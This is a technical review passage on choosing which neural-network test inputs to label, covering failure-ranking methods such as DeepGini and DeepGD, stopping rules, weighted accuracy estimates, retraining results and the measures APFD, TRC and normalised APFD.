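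### How much the search for variety adds

*DeepGD* reports fault detection rates for six combinations of network and image dataset. The table gives the averages, in per cent.

| Method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 20.7 | 30.8 |
| DeepGini | 42.3 | 53.7 | 67.8 |
| ATS | 42.5 | 54.0 | 66.5 |
| One minus the top probability | 44.2 | 55.8 | 70.2 |
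| DeepGD | 47.3 | 58.2 | 72.0 |

The simple scores reveal far more faults than random choice, so repeated faults at the top of the ranking don't cancel out the benefit of finding more failures. ATS does about as well as DeepGini. DeepGD reveals the most faults on average at budgets of 100, 300 and 500 labels, but only three or four more than one minus the top probability at each budget.

The paper calls DeepGD "the only technique we can confidently recommend", because the second-best method changes from one network to another and a wrong choice could lose up to 14 percentage points. That loss comes from using DeepGini on one digit-classification network. Selecting inputs by one minus the top probability was at most 5 points behind DeepGD on every network and at every budget. DeepGD's score varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 2.1 points.

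Variety helps only when the chosen inputs are also likely to be failures. When Zhang and colleagues selected inputs for geometric diversity alone, they found no more clusters than random selection did, presumably because the classifier got most of those inputs right. CAFD has no step for increasing variety, yet it had a higher fault detection rate than RTS at every budget tested.

DeepGD's small lead may also come partly from how the paper counts faults. DeepGD spreads its selection over the VGG-16 feature space, and the paper counts faults by clustering on features from the same network. A selection spread over that space will tend to reach more clusters, even if several of them have the same cause. ATS and the simple scores use only output probabilities, so they don't have this advantage.

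Aghababaeyan and colleagues had checked for a related problem. They clustered all the test images, including those the network classified correctly, and drew random samples to see whether samples that covered more of these clusters also covered more faults. They found no significant positive correlation on the two networks they tested. This is somewhat reassuring, but their random samples consisted mostly of correctly classified images. DeepGD selects uncertain images, many of which are failures, so spreading them out more directly affects how many fault clusters they reach. Counting the faults again with a different feature extractor would be a stronger check.

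Researchers can also repeat the count with different clustering settings. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) does this for seven programs that generate failing inputs. Raising the similarity required within a cluster from 0.95 to 0.99 increased one program's cluster count from 10,982 to 12,021, but the order of the seven stayed the same. A change of this size could not affect the lead of the top two programs, which had nearly twice as many clusters as the rest, but it could easily erase a lead of three or four faults out of about 150.

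## Choosing the budget, stopping, and using the labels

A team still has to decide how many inputs to label, whichever method it uses to order the pool. Most experiments don't address this decision because their budgets are fixed in advance, and those budgets differ widely.

### Budgets in published experiments

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues kept the budgets for CAFD between 1 and 12% of the pool because teams can usually label only a few inputs. Li and colleagues tested DuFP at 1, 3, 5 and 10%, and then in steps of ten points up to 90%. Zhang and colleagues set their budgets as counts, from 50 to 200 inputs, for pools of about 5,600 to 25,000.

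Even a small percentage of a large pool can be a lot of work to label. A 12% budget would mean labeling 6,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs in the CAFD tests. In the largest DuFP pool, a 90% budget would mean labeling 63,000 of the 70,000 texts, and a team able to label that many would hardly need a ranking.

A percentage is also hard to interpret without the model's error rate. Of the networks that Li and colleagues tested, one misclassifies about 20% of its pool and another about 1%.

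| | CIFAR-10 photographs | DBPedia texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Error rate | 19.7% | 0.97% |
| Failures in the pool | 1,970 | 679 |
| Labels at a 1% budget | 100 | 700 |
| Most failures these labels can reveal | 100 (5% of all) | 679 (all) |
| Labels at a 10% budget | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Most failures these labels can reveal | 1,000 (51% of all) | 679 (all) |

On the photographs, a 1% budget misses at least 95% of the failures, however good the ranking. On the texts, a perfect ranking would find every failure within a 1% budget, with 21 labels left over. With a 10% budget, at least 6,321 of the 7,000 text labels must go to inputs the classifier gets right, so a hit rate of 9% would be close to perfect. The same hit rate on the photographs would be less than half of what random choice achieves.

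Comparing the budget with the number of failures the team expects is more informative. The team can estimate this number by labelling a small random sample and multiplying the classifier's error rate on it by the size of the pool. The estimate is rough when failures are rare, since 100 random texts from the DBPedia pool would contain one failure on average.

### What labels cost in a driving project

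Few papers give prices for labels. One exception is *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020), by the group that introduced surprise adequacy. The group worked with Hyundai Motor on a network that divides road images into regions such as lanes, road markings and vehicles. To label such an image, a person has to colour in every region, which takes far longer than naming one object.

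Hyundai keeps its own costs confidential, so the paper uses the public prices of Google Cloud's labelling service. Paying one worker to colour one region cost $0.87, or slightly less in bulk. An image typically has five to ten regions, and the paper assumes three workers per image for reliability, so labelling an image costs between $13 and $26. At 24 images per second, labelling one second of video costs roughly $300 to $600.

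Kim and colleagues studied how many images Hyundai could leave unlabelled. They ranked 2,186 test images by MDSA, the fast variant of surprise adequacy, and simulated skipping the least surprising ones, which mostly showed empty road. In the simulation, they accepted the network's output as correct for every skipped image. At the prices above, labelling all 2,186 images would cost about $29,000 to $57,000, so skipping half would save about $14,000 to $28,000.

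To measure the resulting error, they compared the network's regions with existing labels. They calculated overlap as the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions divided by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match. When they skipped 40% of the images, the average overlap for vehicles on the skipped images was almost 0.9. When they skipped up to half, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an overlap below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings.

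Kim and colleagues call the inaccuracy at savings of up to 50% "negligible", but that depends on the overlap threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient for a car that has to locate other vehicles, and the share of unacceptable images rose as they raised it. A team would also have to run a pilot study first, because it needs labels to measure how much error a given saving would cause. Kim and colleagues tested only surprise scores, so their results don't show whether a softmax score would have saved as much.

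### A rule for when to stop

A team that labels inputs one at a time can decide after each label whether to continue. Shen and colleagues base their stopping rule, AdaStop, on what a label costs and what a failure is worth. Let $c$ be the cost of one label and $v$ the value of finding one failure. If $T$ labels reveal $F(T)$ failures, the net value is

$$V(T) = v\,F(T) - c\,T$$

If the next input has probability $p$ of being a failure, labelling it adds $vp - c$ on average. This is positive as long as

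$$p > \frac{c}{v}$$

A good ranking puts likely failures first, so $p$ falls as the team works down the list. The team should stop when $p$ reaches $c/v$, because later labels are not worth their cost. If a label costs 1 and finding a failure is worth 20, the break-even rate is 0.05, or one failure in 20 labels.

AdaStop estimates $p$ for the next input from the share of failures among the last 20 labelled inputs. It stops when this share is below $c/v$, provided the team has labelled at least 50 inputs.

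In the CIFAR-10 example from the first section, a label costs 1 and finding a failure is worth 20. AdaStop stopped after 2,348 labels, having found 945 of the 1,196 failures, for a net value of $945 \times 20 - 2{,}348 = 16{,}552$. Labelling all 10,000 photographs would have given a net value of $1{,}196 \times 20 - 10{,}000 = 13{,}920$.

Labelling everything is a weak baseline because it is a poor plan whenever failures are rare. On a pool of 26,032 images of house numbers with 1,159 failures, labelling everything would have lost 2,852, while AdaStop gained about 12,850. The other stopping rules in the paper are a harder test, and all of them used the same CIFAR-10 ranking.

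| Stop when | Share of pool labelled | Share of failures found | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 5% of the last 20 labels are failures (AdaStop) | 23.5% | 79.0% | 16,552 |
| the AdaStop condition persists for a few more labels | 27.6% | 85.4% | 17,659 |
| 50 predictions in a row are correct | 32.9% | 90.1% | 18,272 |
| 100 predictions in a row are correct | 56.1% | 98.8% | 18,015 |
| a cautious upper estimate of the failure rate is below 5% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 17,647 |
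| the pool is empty | 100% | 100% | 13,920 |

AdaStop earned less than every other rule except labelling the whole pool. Even a fixed budget of half the pool earned more, at about 18,400. AdaStop stopped too early, because the 940 labels between its stopping point and that of the 50-in-a-row rule revealed 133 more failures, a rate of 14%, which is almost three times the break-even rate. The next 2,300 or so labels revealed failures at a rate of about 4%, which is below break-even, so stopping after 50 correct predictions in a row was close to ideal here.

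The derivation is sound, but 20 labels are too few to estimate a rate near 5%. The share of failures among 20 labels can only be 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on, so any threshold up to 0.05 stops labeling only after 20 correct predictions in a row. Shen and colleagues found that thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 all stopped at the same label and attribute this to sharp drops in the failure rate, but with a window of 20, these thresholds could not have given different results.

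Much of the cost information a team supplies therefore has no effect on when the rule stops. If a failure is worth 100 instead of 20, the break-even rate falls to 0.01 and the team should label many more inputs. AdaStop still stops after 2,348 labels, for a net value of 92,152, whereas labelling the whole pool would bring 109,600.

Runs of 20 correct predictions are also common while failures are still frequent. If 20% of the inputs at some point in the ranking are failures, such a run appears after about 430 labels on average. In Shen and colleagues' own test with a random order, the failure rate stayed at about 12%, well above break-even, so the right choice was to label the entire pool, but the rule stopped after about 1% of it. At that failure rate, a run of 20 correct predictions takes only about 100 labels to appear.

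A longer run is safer, and the run should be longer when a failure is worth more relative to a label. If the failure rate is exactly $c/v$, a run of about $3v/c$ correct predictions has a probability of roughly 5%. This suggests waiting for about 60 correct predictions in a row when a failure is worth 20 labels, and about 300 when it is worth 100. These are rough minimums, because a team that checks after every label has many opportunities to see such a run by chance.

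AdaStop adapts to the model's error rate. On a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 30% of its pool, it stopped after 65% of the inputs had been labelled. But it values every failure equally, even when several come from the same fault. It also assumes that failures become steadily rarer down the list, so the team stops long before reaching any group of confident mistakes near the end. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that failures in unexpected parts of the ranking could violate this assumption.

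### Estimating accuracy from the same labels

When labelling ends, the team knows the model's error rate on the labelled inputs. If the team chose those inputs to find failures, this rate is a poor estimate of the model's error rate on the whole pool.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 uncertain inputs, of which the model misclassifies 40%, and 9,000 others, of which it misclassifies 2%. That makes 400 + 180 = 580 failures and a true error rate of 5.8%. A team labels 100 random inputs from each group and finds 40 + 2 = 42 failures. The raw error rate is 42 out of 200, or 21%. It is far too high because uncertain inputs make up half of the labels but only a tenth of the pool. Weighting each group by its share of the pool corrects this:

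$$0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 5.8\%$$

The same correction works for single inputs. Let $N$ be the size of the pool, $S$ the labelled sample and $\pi_i$ the probability that input $i$ enters the sample. With $z_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a correct prediction, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

In the example, $\pi_i$ is 1/10 for an uncertain input and 1/90 for any other. Each of the 40 failures among the uncertain inputs therefore counts as 10 failures, and each of the 2 among the other inputs counts as 90, so the estimated failure rate is $(40 \times 10 + 2 \times 90)/10{,}000 = 5.8\%$.

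No such correction exists for labels from the top of a ranking. Inputs below the cut-off had no chance of entering the sample, so no labelled input can represent them. If the team had labelled the 200 most uncertain inputs, it would have measured an error rate of about 40% on those inputs and learned nothing about the other 9,000.

Weighted sampling can estimate the error rate more accurately than an ordinary random sample. The typical chance error of a random sample of $n$ labels is $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$, where $e$ is the true error rate. For 200 labels from this pool, that is 1.65 percentage points, and the sample contains about 12 failures. The weighted sample has a typical error of 1.35 points and contains about 42 failures. Its weakness is that each failure in the large group has a heavy weight, so one more failure there would have raised the estimate from 5.8% to 6.7%.

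Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, applied this idea to neural networks. They argue that a representative sample wastes labels when a network is accurate, because nearly all of the labelled inputs turn out to be correct predictions. Their method, DeepEST, draws inputs one at a time:

1. The program draws the first input at random.
2. For each further input, it makes a weighted draw with probability 0.8. The weights favour likely failures, which it identifies by low confidence, high surprise or a combination of the two, and they also depend on the inputs already drawn.
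3. Otherwise it draws at random from the rest of the pool, so that every input keeps some chance of selection.
4. When the budget runs out, it corrects the estimate for the unequal chances.

In tests on five combinations of network and dataset, DeepEST's accuracy estimates were about as precise as those of earlier sampling methods, and its samples contained 5 to 30 times as many failures. *DeepSample* (2024) extends the approach to a family of methods that sample with unequal probabilities.

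Zhang and colleagues got a much less favourable result. They compared the accuracy on each method's labelled inputs with the accuracy on the whole pool. The table gives the average difference over their 22 classification settings.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.97 |
| Geometric diversity | 2.19 |
| DeepEST | 22.68 |
| DeepGini | 35.87 |
| DSA | 73.07 |

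The large errors for DeepGini and DSA are expected, but the figure for DeepEST is misleading. Zhang and colleagues define the estimate as the plain accuracy on the selected inputs, which leaves out the weights that DeepEST uses to correct the estimate in its last step. Their results for one digit classifier support this reading. DeepEST found 38 failures in an average of 125 labels, a raw error rate of about 30%, while the true rate was 5%. The reported estimation error, 25.57 points, is almost exactly the difference between those rates. The comparison therefore shows how far off the estimate can be when a team leaves out the weights, but it doesn't test the method that Guerriero and colleagues proposed.

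A team that wants to avoid weights can split its labeling budget between randomly chosen inputs and inputs from the top of a ranking. The random part gives an unbiased accuracy estimate and a base error rate for judging the ranking. It may also include confident mistakes that uncertainty scores miss. But it needs a fair number of labels. If the classifier's error rate is 5%, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 random labels.

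### Retraining on the labels

Labelled inputs can also serve as new training data. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) treats this as a way to offset part of the labelling effort. The experiments give only limited support for choosing the network's own mistakes as training data, even though it seems natural that a network would learn most from them.

Weiss and Tonella ran the most careful test. They split each test set into two parts, chose new training inputs from one part, and measured accuracy on the other. They repeated this with 100 networks per task and also retrained on randomly chosen inputs, a comparison missing from the original DeepGini experiments. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the pools that included corrupted inputs.

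| Task | Before retraining | Random choice | DeepGini | DSA | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.68 | 95.52 | 96.41 | 96.32 | 93.65 |
| Clothing | 72.17 | 75.20 | 76.50 | 76.61 | 73.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.74 | 65.66 | 66.23 | 66.04 | 65.64 |
| Film reviews | 80.28 | 81.45 | 81.82 | 81.93 | 81.43 |

DeepGini beat random choice on all four tasks, by 0.4 to 1.3 points, but random choice achieved 62% to 76% of DeepGini's total gain. On digits, choosing inputs by coverage produced no gain from the new data. On clothing, coverage gained one point and random choice gained three, so coverage would have looked like a success without the random comparison.

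On ordinary test data, the choice of inputs hardly affected accuracy after retraining. DeepGini beat random choice by only 0.07 to 0.17 points, and retraining changed accuracy by less than half a point. The networks had already learned from plenty of similar data. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DSA and the uncertainty baselines for retraining, although DSA was worse at ranking failures in the same study.

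Zhang and colleagues found even less benefit from choosing the inputs. Ten of the methods they tested also apply to a steering task, so the averages for these methods cover all 30 settings. Random choice gained 4.04 points and the best method, LSA, gained 4.46. On classifiers alone, k-multisection coverage gained the most, at 4.37 points, compared with 4.31 for geometric diversity and 3.59 for DeepGini. One pool of partly adversarial digits accounts for 1.7 of the 4.37 points. On that pool, coverage raised accuracy by 37.4 points and random choice raised it by 38.3.

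DSA's average of −0.28 also depends on two pools of Android apps that were newer than the training data, where accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points. Without these pools, DSA's average would be a gain of 2.25 points. For the Android classifiers, Zhang and colleagues retrained on the selected inputs alone, because this had worked better on average than adding them to the old training data. At least 120 of the roughly 125 inputs that DSA selected from each of these pools were ones the classifier had misclassified, and a network that trains only on its mistakes may well get worse at the inputs it used to classify correctly. DSA did well when Weiss and Tonella added the new inputs to the original training data.

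The best method for retraining also changed with the budget. A diversity score that measures how much the features of the chosen inputs vary ranked last with 50 labels and first with 200, and its average gain rose from 0.89 to 4.76 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried budgets of 500 to 1,000 labels on one film-review classifier. At those budgets, geometric diversity gained 4.9 points and random choice gained 4.5, while k-multisection coverage, which did best overall at small budgets, lost 0.18.

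The driving study had a similar outcome. Kim and colleagues trained a network on 16,750 images, then on the same images plus 10, 20 or 30% more. The additional images all showed vehicles and were either high in surprise, low in surprise or chosen at random. The table gives the average overlap for vehicle bodies, which was 0.383 without the additional images.

| Additional images | Very surprising | Unsurprising | Random |
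|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 20% | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 30% | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Each kind of image ranked first once, and the results for vehicle wheels followed the same pattern. Adding any images raised the overlap by at least 0.04, but the choice of images changed it by at most 0.015. Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprising images help most when a team can add only a few. The evidence is thin because they trained one network per cell and the lead at 10% is only 0.002.

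A team that labels inputs mainly to find failures loses little by adding those inputs to its training data afterwards. For a team that labels mainly to retrain, a random sample is a strong alternative and also gives an accuracy estimate. That estimate applies only to the old model. The team needs new labels to measure the retrained model, because the original labelled inputs are now training data.

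## Measuring how well a ranking finds failures

Researchers compare rankings of a pool with known labels by looking up the positions of the failures in each ranking. Four measures turn these positions into a score, and the ranking that scores better on one measure can score worse on another.

### Four measures on one ordering

Let $N$ be the number of inputs in the pool, $F$ the number of failures among them, $b$ the labelling budget, and $D$ the number of failures among the first $b$ inputs of the ranking. Three of the measures depend on the budget:

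$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{D}{b}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{D}{F}, \qquad \mathrm{TRC} = \frac{D}{\min(b, F)}$$

Recall is the share of all failures that the team has found, and $\min(b, F)$ is the most failures that $b$ labels could reveal.

APFD scores the whole ordering and has no budget. If $o_i$ is the position of the $i$-th failure, then

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_F}{N F} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

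Suppose a ranking of 10 inputs has failures at positions 1, 2 and 5. The positions add up to 8, so APFD is $1 - 8/30 + 1/20 = 0.783$. A perfect ranking would put the failures at positions 1, 2 and 3 and score $1 - 6/30 + 1/20 = 0.85$. The other three measures change with the budget.

| Labels | Failures found | Hit rate | Recall | TRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
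| 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 100% | 100% |

TRC equals the hit rate while there are fewer labels than failures, and equals recall once there are more.

For one pool and one budget, hit rate, recall and TRC always put the methods in the same order, because each divides $D$ by a number that is the same for every method. They differ in how large the gaps between methods look. Li and colleagues' TestRank paper gives the example of 10,000 inputs with 2,000 failures and a budget of 100 labels. Recall can then only lie between 0 and 5%, so even the best and worst possible rankings look similar. TRC can range from 0 to 100% for the same rankings.

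Comparing hit rates from different pools also requires the model's error rate on each pool. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, random choice had a hit rate of 49% on a half-adversarial pool of digits, where the model's error rate was 50%. DeepGini had a hit rate of 41% on ordinary digits, where the error rate was 1.3%.

APFD comes from software testing, where $o_i$ was the position of the first test to reveal fault $i$. *TERMINATOR* (2019) and most work on neural networks apply the same formula to failed tests instead. The two versions can give different scores. If the failures at positions 1 and 2 in the example had the same cause, there would be two faults, first revealed at positions 1 and 5, and the original APFD would be $1 - 6/20 + 1/20 = 0.75$.

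### Why TRC often falls and then rises

Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs contains 100 failures. A ranking finds 45 of them with 50 labels, 70 with 100 labels and 85 with 200 labels. TRC falls from 90% to 70% and then rises to 85%, even though the ranking finds failures less and less often as labelling continues.

Up to 100 labels, TRC is the hit rate, which falls because the most obvious failures come first. Beyond 100 labels, the denominator stays at 100 while the number of failures found can only grow, so TRC can't fall any further. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute the initial fall to the growing denominator. This explanation is incomplete, because the denominator grows just as fast for a perfect ordering, whose TRC stays at 100%. TRC falls only when newly labelled inputs contain a smaller share of failures than the earlier ones. (The fault detection rate can dip for a similar reason.)

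Averaging TRC over several pools can mix hit rates with recall. At a budget of 5%, TRC is a hit rate for a classifier that gets 20% of its pool wrong, but recall for one that gets 4% wrong. A higher TRC at a budget of 10% than at 5% also does not mean that the extra labels were better spent.

### When APFD favours the wrong ranking

APFD gives every position in the pool equal influence, including those the team will never reach. Suppose a pool has 20 inputs and 4 failures. Ordering A has the failures at positions 1, 2, 19 and 20, and ordering B has them at positions 5 to 8.

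| | Ordering A | Ordering B |
|---|---|---|
| APFD | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Failures found with 2 labels | 2 | 0 |
| Failures found with 4 labels | 2 | 0 |
| Failures found with 8 labels | 2 | 4 |

A's APFD is no better than a random order's, and B's is clearly better. But a team that can label only two inputs finds two failures with A and none with B. The two failures at the end of A greatly lower its APFD, although they make no difference to this team.

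Abbasishahkoo and colleagues point out that calculating APFD on only the first $b$ inputs does not solve the problem, because the methods may have found different numbers of failures. Suppose one method's first 10 inputs contain a single failure, at position 1, and another's contain five, at positions 1 to 5. With $N = 10$, the first method scores 0.95 and the second 0.75, although the second found more failures.

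Normalised APFD corrects for this by starting from the share of all failures that the method found. *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration* (2018) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{NAPFD} = p - \frac{\sum o_i}{D\,b} + \frac{p}{2b}, \qquad p = \frac{D}{F}$$

where the sum covers only the failures found. If the pool contains 10 failures in all, the first method now scores 0.005 and the second 0.225.

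Another option is to average TRC over a range of budgets. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) uses budgets from a tenth of the number of failures up to the full number. Over budgets of one to four labels, A averages 0.79 and B averages 0. This average suits a team with at most four labels, but it leaves out B's advantage at eight.

A third option is the area ratio that Byun and colleagues used, which is the area under a method's curve of failures found divided by the area under the curve for a perfect ordering. *ActGraph* (2022) calculates this ratio for the first 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs and for the whole pool. Early finds raise the ratio more than late ones, so a method can score higher despite finding fewer failures by the end of the budget. Over the first eight inputs, A scores 0.58 and B 0.38, although B has found all four failures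 and A only two. If the team will label all eight inputs anyway, the number of failures found is the better guide.

### The ceiling of APFD

The upper limit on APFD, one minus half the error rate, follows from the formula. A perfect ordering has the failures at positions 1 to $F$, which add up to $F(F+1)/2$. Its APFD is therefore

$$1 - \frac{F(F+1)}{2NF} + \frac{1}{2N} = 1 - \frac{F}{2N} = 1 - \frac{e}{2}$$

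where $e = F/N$ is the model's error rate on the pool. If the model misclassifies half the pool, no ordering can score above 0.75. The worst ordering scores $e/2$.

Adding corrupted or adversarial inputs usually raises the error rate and so lowers the ceiling. Li and colleagues, who developed DuFP, attribute the lower scores on such pools to the model's reduced ability to capture patterns in the data. This may well be part of the reason, but a lower ceiling would reduce the scores even if the method separated failures from correct predictions just as well.

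A simple rescaling removes the effect of the error rate. Pair every failure with every correctly classified input, and let $P$ be the share of pairs in which the failure ranks first. Then

$$P = \frac{\mathrm{APFD} - e/2}{1 - e}$$

At any error rate, $P$ is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for the worst and 0.5 on average for a random one. It is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure in machine learning. In the example with 10 inputs, the failures at positions 1 and 2 each rank ahead of all seven correct inputs, and the failure at position 5 ranks ahead of five. $P$ is therefore 19/21, or 0.905, which matches the formula's result, $(0.783 - 0.15)/0.7$.

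The table applies the formula to DeepGini's scores from Weiss and Tonella. The error rates are approximate because they come from the retraining experiment in the same paper, which measured accuracy on only part of each test set.

| Pool | Error rate | Highest possible APFD | DeepGini's APFD | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.9% | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.99 |
| Digits, with corrupted images | 6.3% | 0.968 | 0.878 | 0.90 |
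| Clothing, ordinary | 9.9% | 0.951 | 0.864 | 0.90 |
| Clothing, with corrupted images | 27.8% | 0.861 | 0.724 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 30.8% | 0.846 | 0.709 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, with corrupted images | 35.3% | 0.824 | 0.689 | 0.79 |

On clothing, APFD fell by 14 points when the pool included corrupted images, but $P$ fell by only 9. On digits, most of the drop remained after rescaling, so DeepGini did rank that pool less well.

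Rescaling can also change which pool looks harder. In the DuFP experiments, DeepGini scored 0.887 on house numbers, where the error rate was 4.6%, and 0.869 on ImageNet-100, where it was 11.2%. The rescaled values, $P$, are 0.906 and 0.916, so DeepGini separated failures from correct predictions slightly better on ImageNet-100.

When a paper does not report a pool's error rate, the ceiling can be used to estimate a limit on it. DuFP scored 0.851 on an ImageNet-100 pool in which half the images were adversarial. That score is possible only if the model misclassified less than 30% of the pool, so at least half of the attacks must have failed. If every attack on CIFAR-10 had succeeded, the ceiling there would be about 0.70, so two half-adversarial pools can have very different ceilings.

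The area ratio divides by the ceiling, but its scores still aren't comparable across pools with different error rates. A perfect ordering always scores 1, while a random one scores about $1/(2-e)$, which rises with the error rate $e$. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, random orderings scored 0.513 on a pool with 1% failures, 0.650 on one with 45% and 0.915 on an adversarial pool.

On the same network, DeepGini scored 0.898 for the pool with 45% failures and 0.938 for the adversarial pool. The second score is higher, but it is only 27% of the way from a random ordering's score to a perfect ordering's, compared with 71% for the first.

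### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose a team labels the top 100 inputs of a ranking and finds 40 failures. The count is exact for those 100 inputs, but 40% is an estimate of the hit rate to expect on the next pool from the same source. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/100}$, or about 5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 50%.

Estimates from small random samples have even greater relative uncertainty. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen inputs are failures, the 95% interval for the model's error rate runs from about 2% to 11%. A ranking with a hit rate of 40% could therefore be from 4 to 19 times as good as chance, even ignoring the uncertainty in the 40%.

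Recall is just as uncertain, because it depends on the total number of failures, which the tester has to estimate. In a pool of 10,000 inputs, the same interval allows for roughly 200 to 1,100 failures. If the tester has found 150 of them, recall could be anywhere from 13% to 70%.

Comparing two methods on the same pool removes much of the chance variation. Suppose one method finds 45 failures with 100 labels and another finds 40. If the methods ran on different pools, the difference of 5 would have a typical chance error of about 7. On the same pool, the two lists might share 80 inputs, 30 of them failures. The shared inputs cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the other 20 in each list, which contain 15 and 10 failures. The chance error falls to about 3, which makes a lead of 5 suggestive but not conclusive.

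Because training involves chance, a method that does better than another on one network may do worse on a retrained copy, even when both methods share a pool. Weiss and Tonella therefore compared every pair of methods on the same 100 networks per task.

Weiss and Tonella used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two methods on each network and ranks these differences by size. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this one-sided if each difference were equally likely to favour either method. With 39 methods there are 741 pairs, so about 37 p-values would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance if all the methods were equally good. To allow for this, they multiplied every p-value by 741. DeepGini's lead over surprise and coverage methods remained significant, but the differences among the softmax scores did not.

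A statistically significant difference can still be small. Liu and colleagues applied the one-sided version of the test to 14 networks. A method that wins on all 14 gets a p-value of $1/2^{14}$, or 0.00006, whether it wins by 0.1 points or by 10.

The effect sizes common in this literature mostly measure how consistently one method wins, so readers also need the difference in failures found to judge how much a win matters. Liu and colleagues report an effect size of 0.981, out of a maximum of 1, for NCIP's lead over DeepGini, yet on half of the networks NCIP was ahead by at most 1.4 points or slightly behind. The Vargha–Delaney effect size, which Weiss and Tonella used, has the same limitation because it estimates how often one method scores higher than the other.

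The labels for effect sizes can also mislead. Li and colleagues call DuFP's improvements "large" from 0.147 upward, but 0.147 is where a small effect begins on Cliff's delta, the measure that normally uses this threshold. They repeated each experiment five times, but always with the same trained networks. DeepGini orders a nominal pool the same way every time, so the repeats don't measure how the result would vary with a newly trained network.

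Statistical tests can also count the same evidence several times. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues treated MetaSel's results at 14 budgets as separate observations, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with four budgets. But the first 50 inputs of a ranking are also among its first 100 and 200, so a lucky start improves the result at every budget. Independent evidence comes mostly from new pools and newly trained networks rather than extra budgets.

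### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the decision that it has to support.

| Decision | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a ranking is worth using on a new pool | Hit rate | The hit rate of a random sample from the same pool, with intervals for both |
| Whether enough failures have come to light | Recall | The estimated total number of failures and its interval |
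| Which method to use with a known budget | TRC at that budget | The number of failures each method found |
| Which method to use when the budget is uncertain | TRC at several plausible budgets | The budgets at which the lead changes |
| Which method orders a whole pool best | APFD | The model's error rate on the pool |
| Whether a method works equally well on different pools | $P$, the share of correctly ordered pairs | Results for several trained networks per pool |

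For most teams, the third row matters most, because they can label only a small part of the pool and have to choose one method. A paper that reports only APFD does not show them which one to choose. If it also published the positions of the failures in each ranking, readers could calculate every measure in the table for their own budget.

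## How a comparison with uncertainty baselines becomes unfair

Even with a good measure, a comparison is unfair if one method has an easier pool, more information or better settings than the others. In published studies, the new method has had some of these advantages, and DeepGini and the other softmax scores have had others.

### Adversarial pools can favour either side

Part of DeepGini's early reputation comes from results on adversarial images. Feng and colleagues used four attacks to alter handwritten digits and added the altered images to the ordinary test images. DeepGini scored 0.984 on the ordinary images alone and 0.991 on the combined set.

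Weiss and Tonella argue that such pools give all the softmax scores an unfair advantage. Most attacks change an image only enough to change the predicted class, so the wrong class ends up with a probability only slightly higher than the right one. The softmax scores count this near-tie as uncertainty and therefore rank the image near the top.

A stronger attack continues after the wrong class has taken the lead. The table shows made-up probabilities for one photograph of a cat.

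| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| After a minimal attack | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| After a stronger attack | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

DeepGini ranks the minimally attacked photograph first. It ranks the strongly attacked one last, behind the unaltered photograph that the network classifies correctly.

Weiss and Tonella therefore replaced the adversarial images with corrupted ones, whose blur and noise don't depend on the network. DeepGini's APFD on digits was then 87.80%, which they describe as a drop of more than ten points from the original result. But the two figures are on different scales, because Feng and colleagues rescaled APFD to run from the worst possible ordering to the best. On that scale, DeepGini scores about 90% on the corrupted images, so the drop is nine points. The adversarial attacks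 may not explain the whole drop, since the networks and the share of altered images also differed.

*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) supports the same conclusion. It found that the correlation between uncertainty and misclassification was about 0.4 on real data and 0.6 once the data included adversarial inputs.

The opposite happened when Li and colleagues tested DuFP. Each adversarial pool was half ordinary inputs and half attacked ones. For images, a program chose one of five attacks at random each time. The table gives APFD as a percentage.

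| Pool | DeepGini | Threshold coverage, total | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, nominal | 83.7 | 31.9 | 87.5 |
| Clothing, adversarial | 51.6 | 63.5 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, nominal | 77.2 | 46.2 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 49.6 | 54.9 | 55.6 |
| House numbers, nominal | 88.7 | 67.0 | 90.9 |
| House numbers, adversarial | 50.3 | 69.4 | 65.8 |

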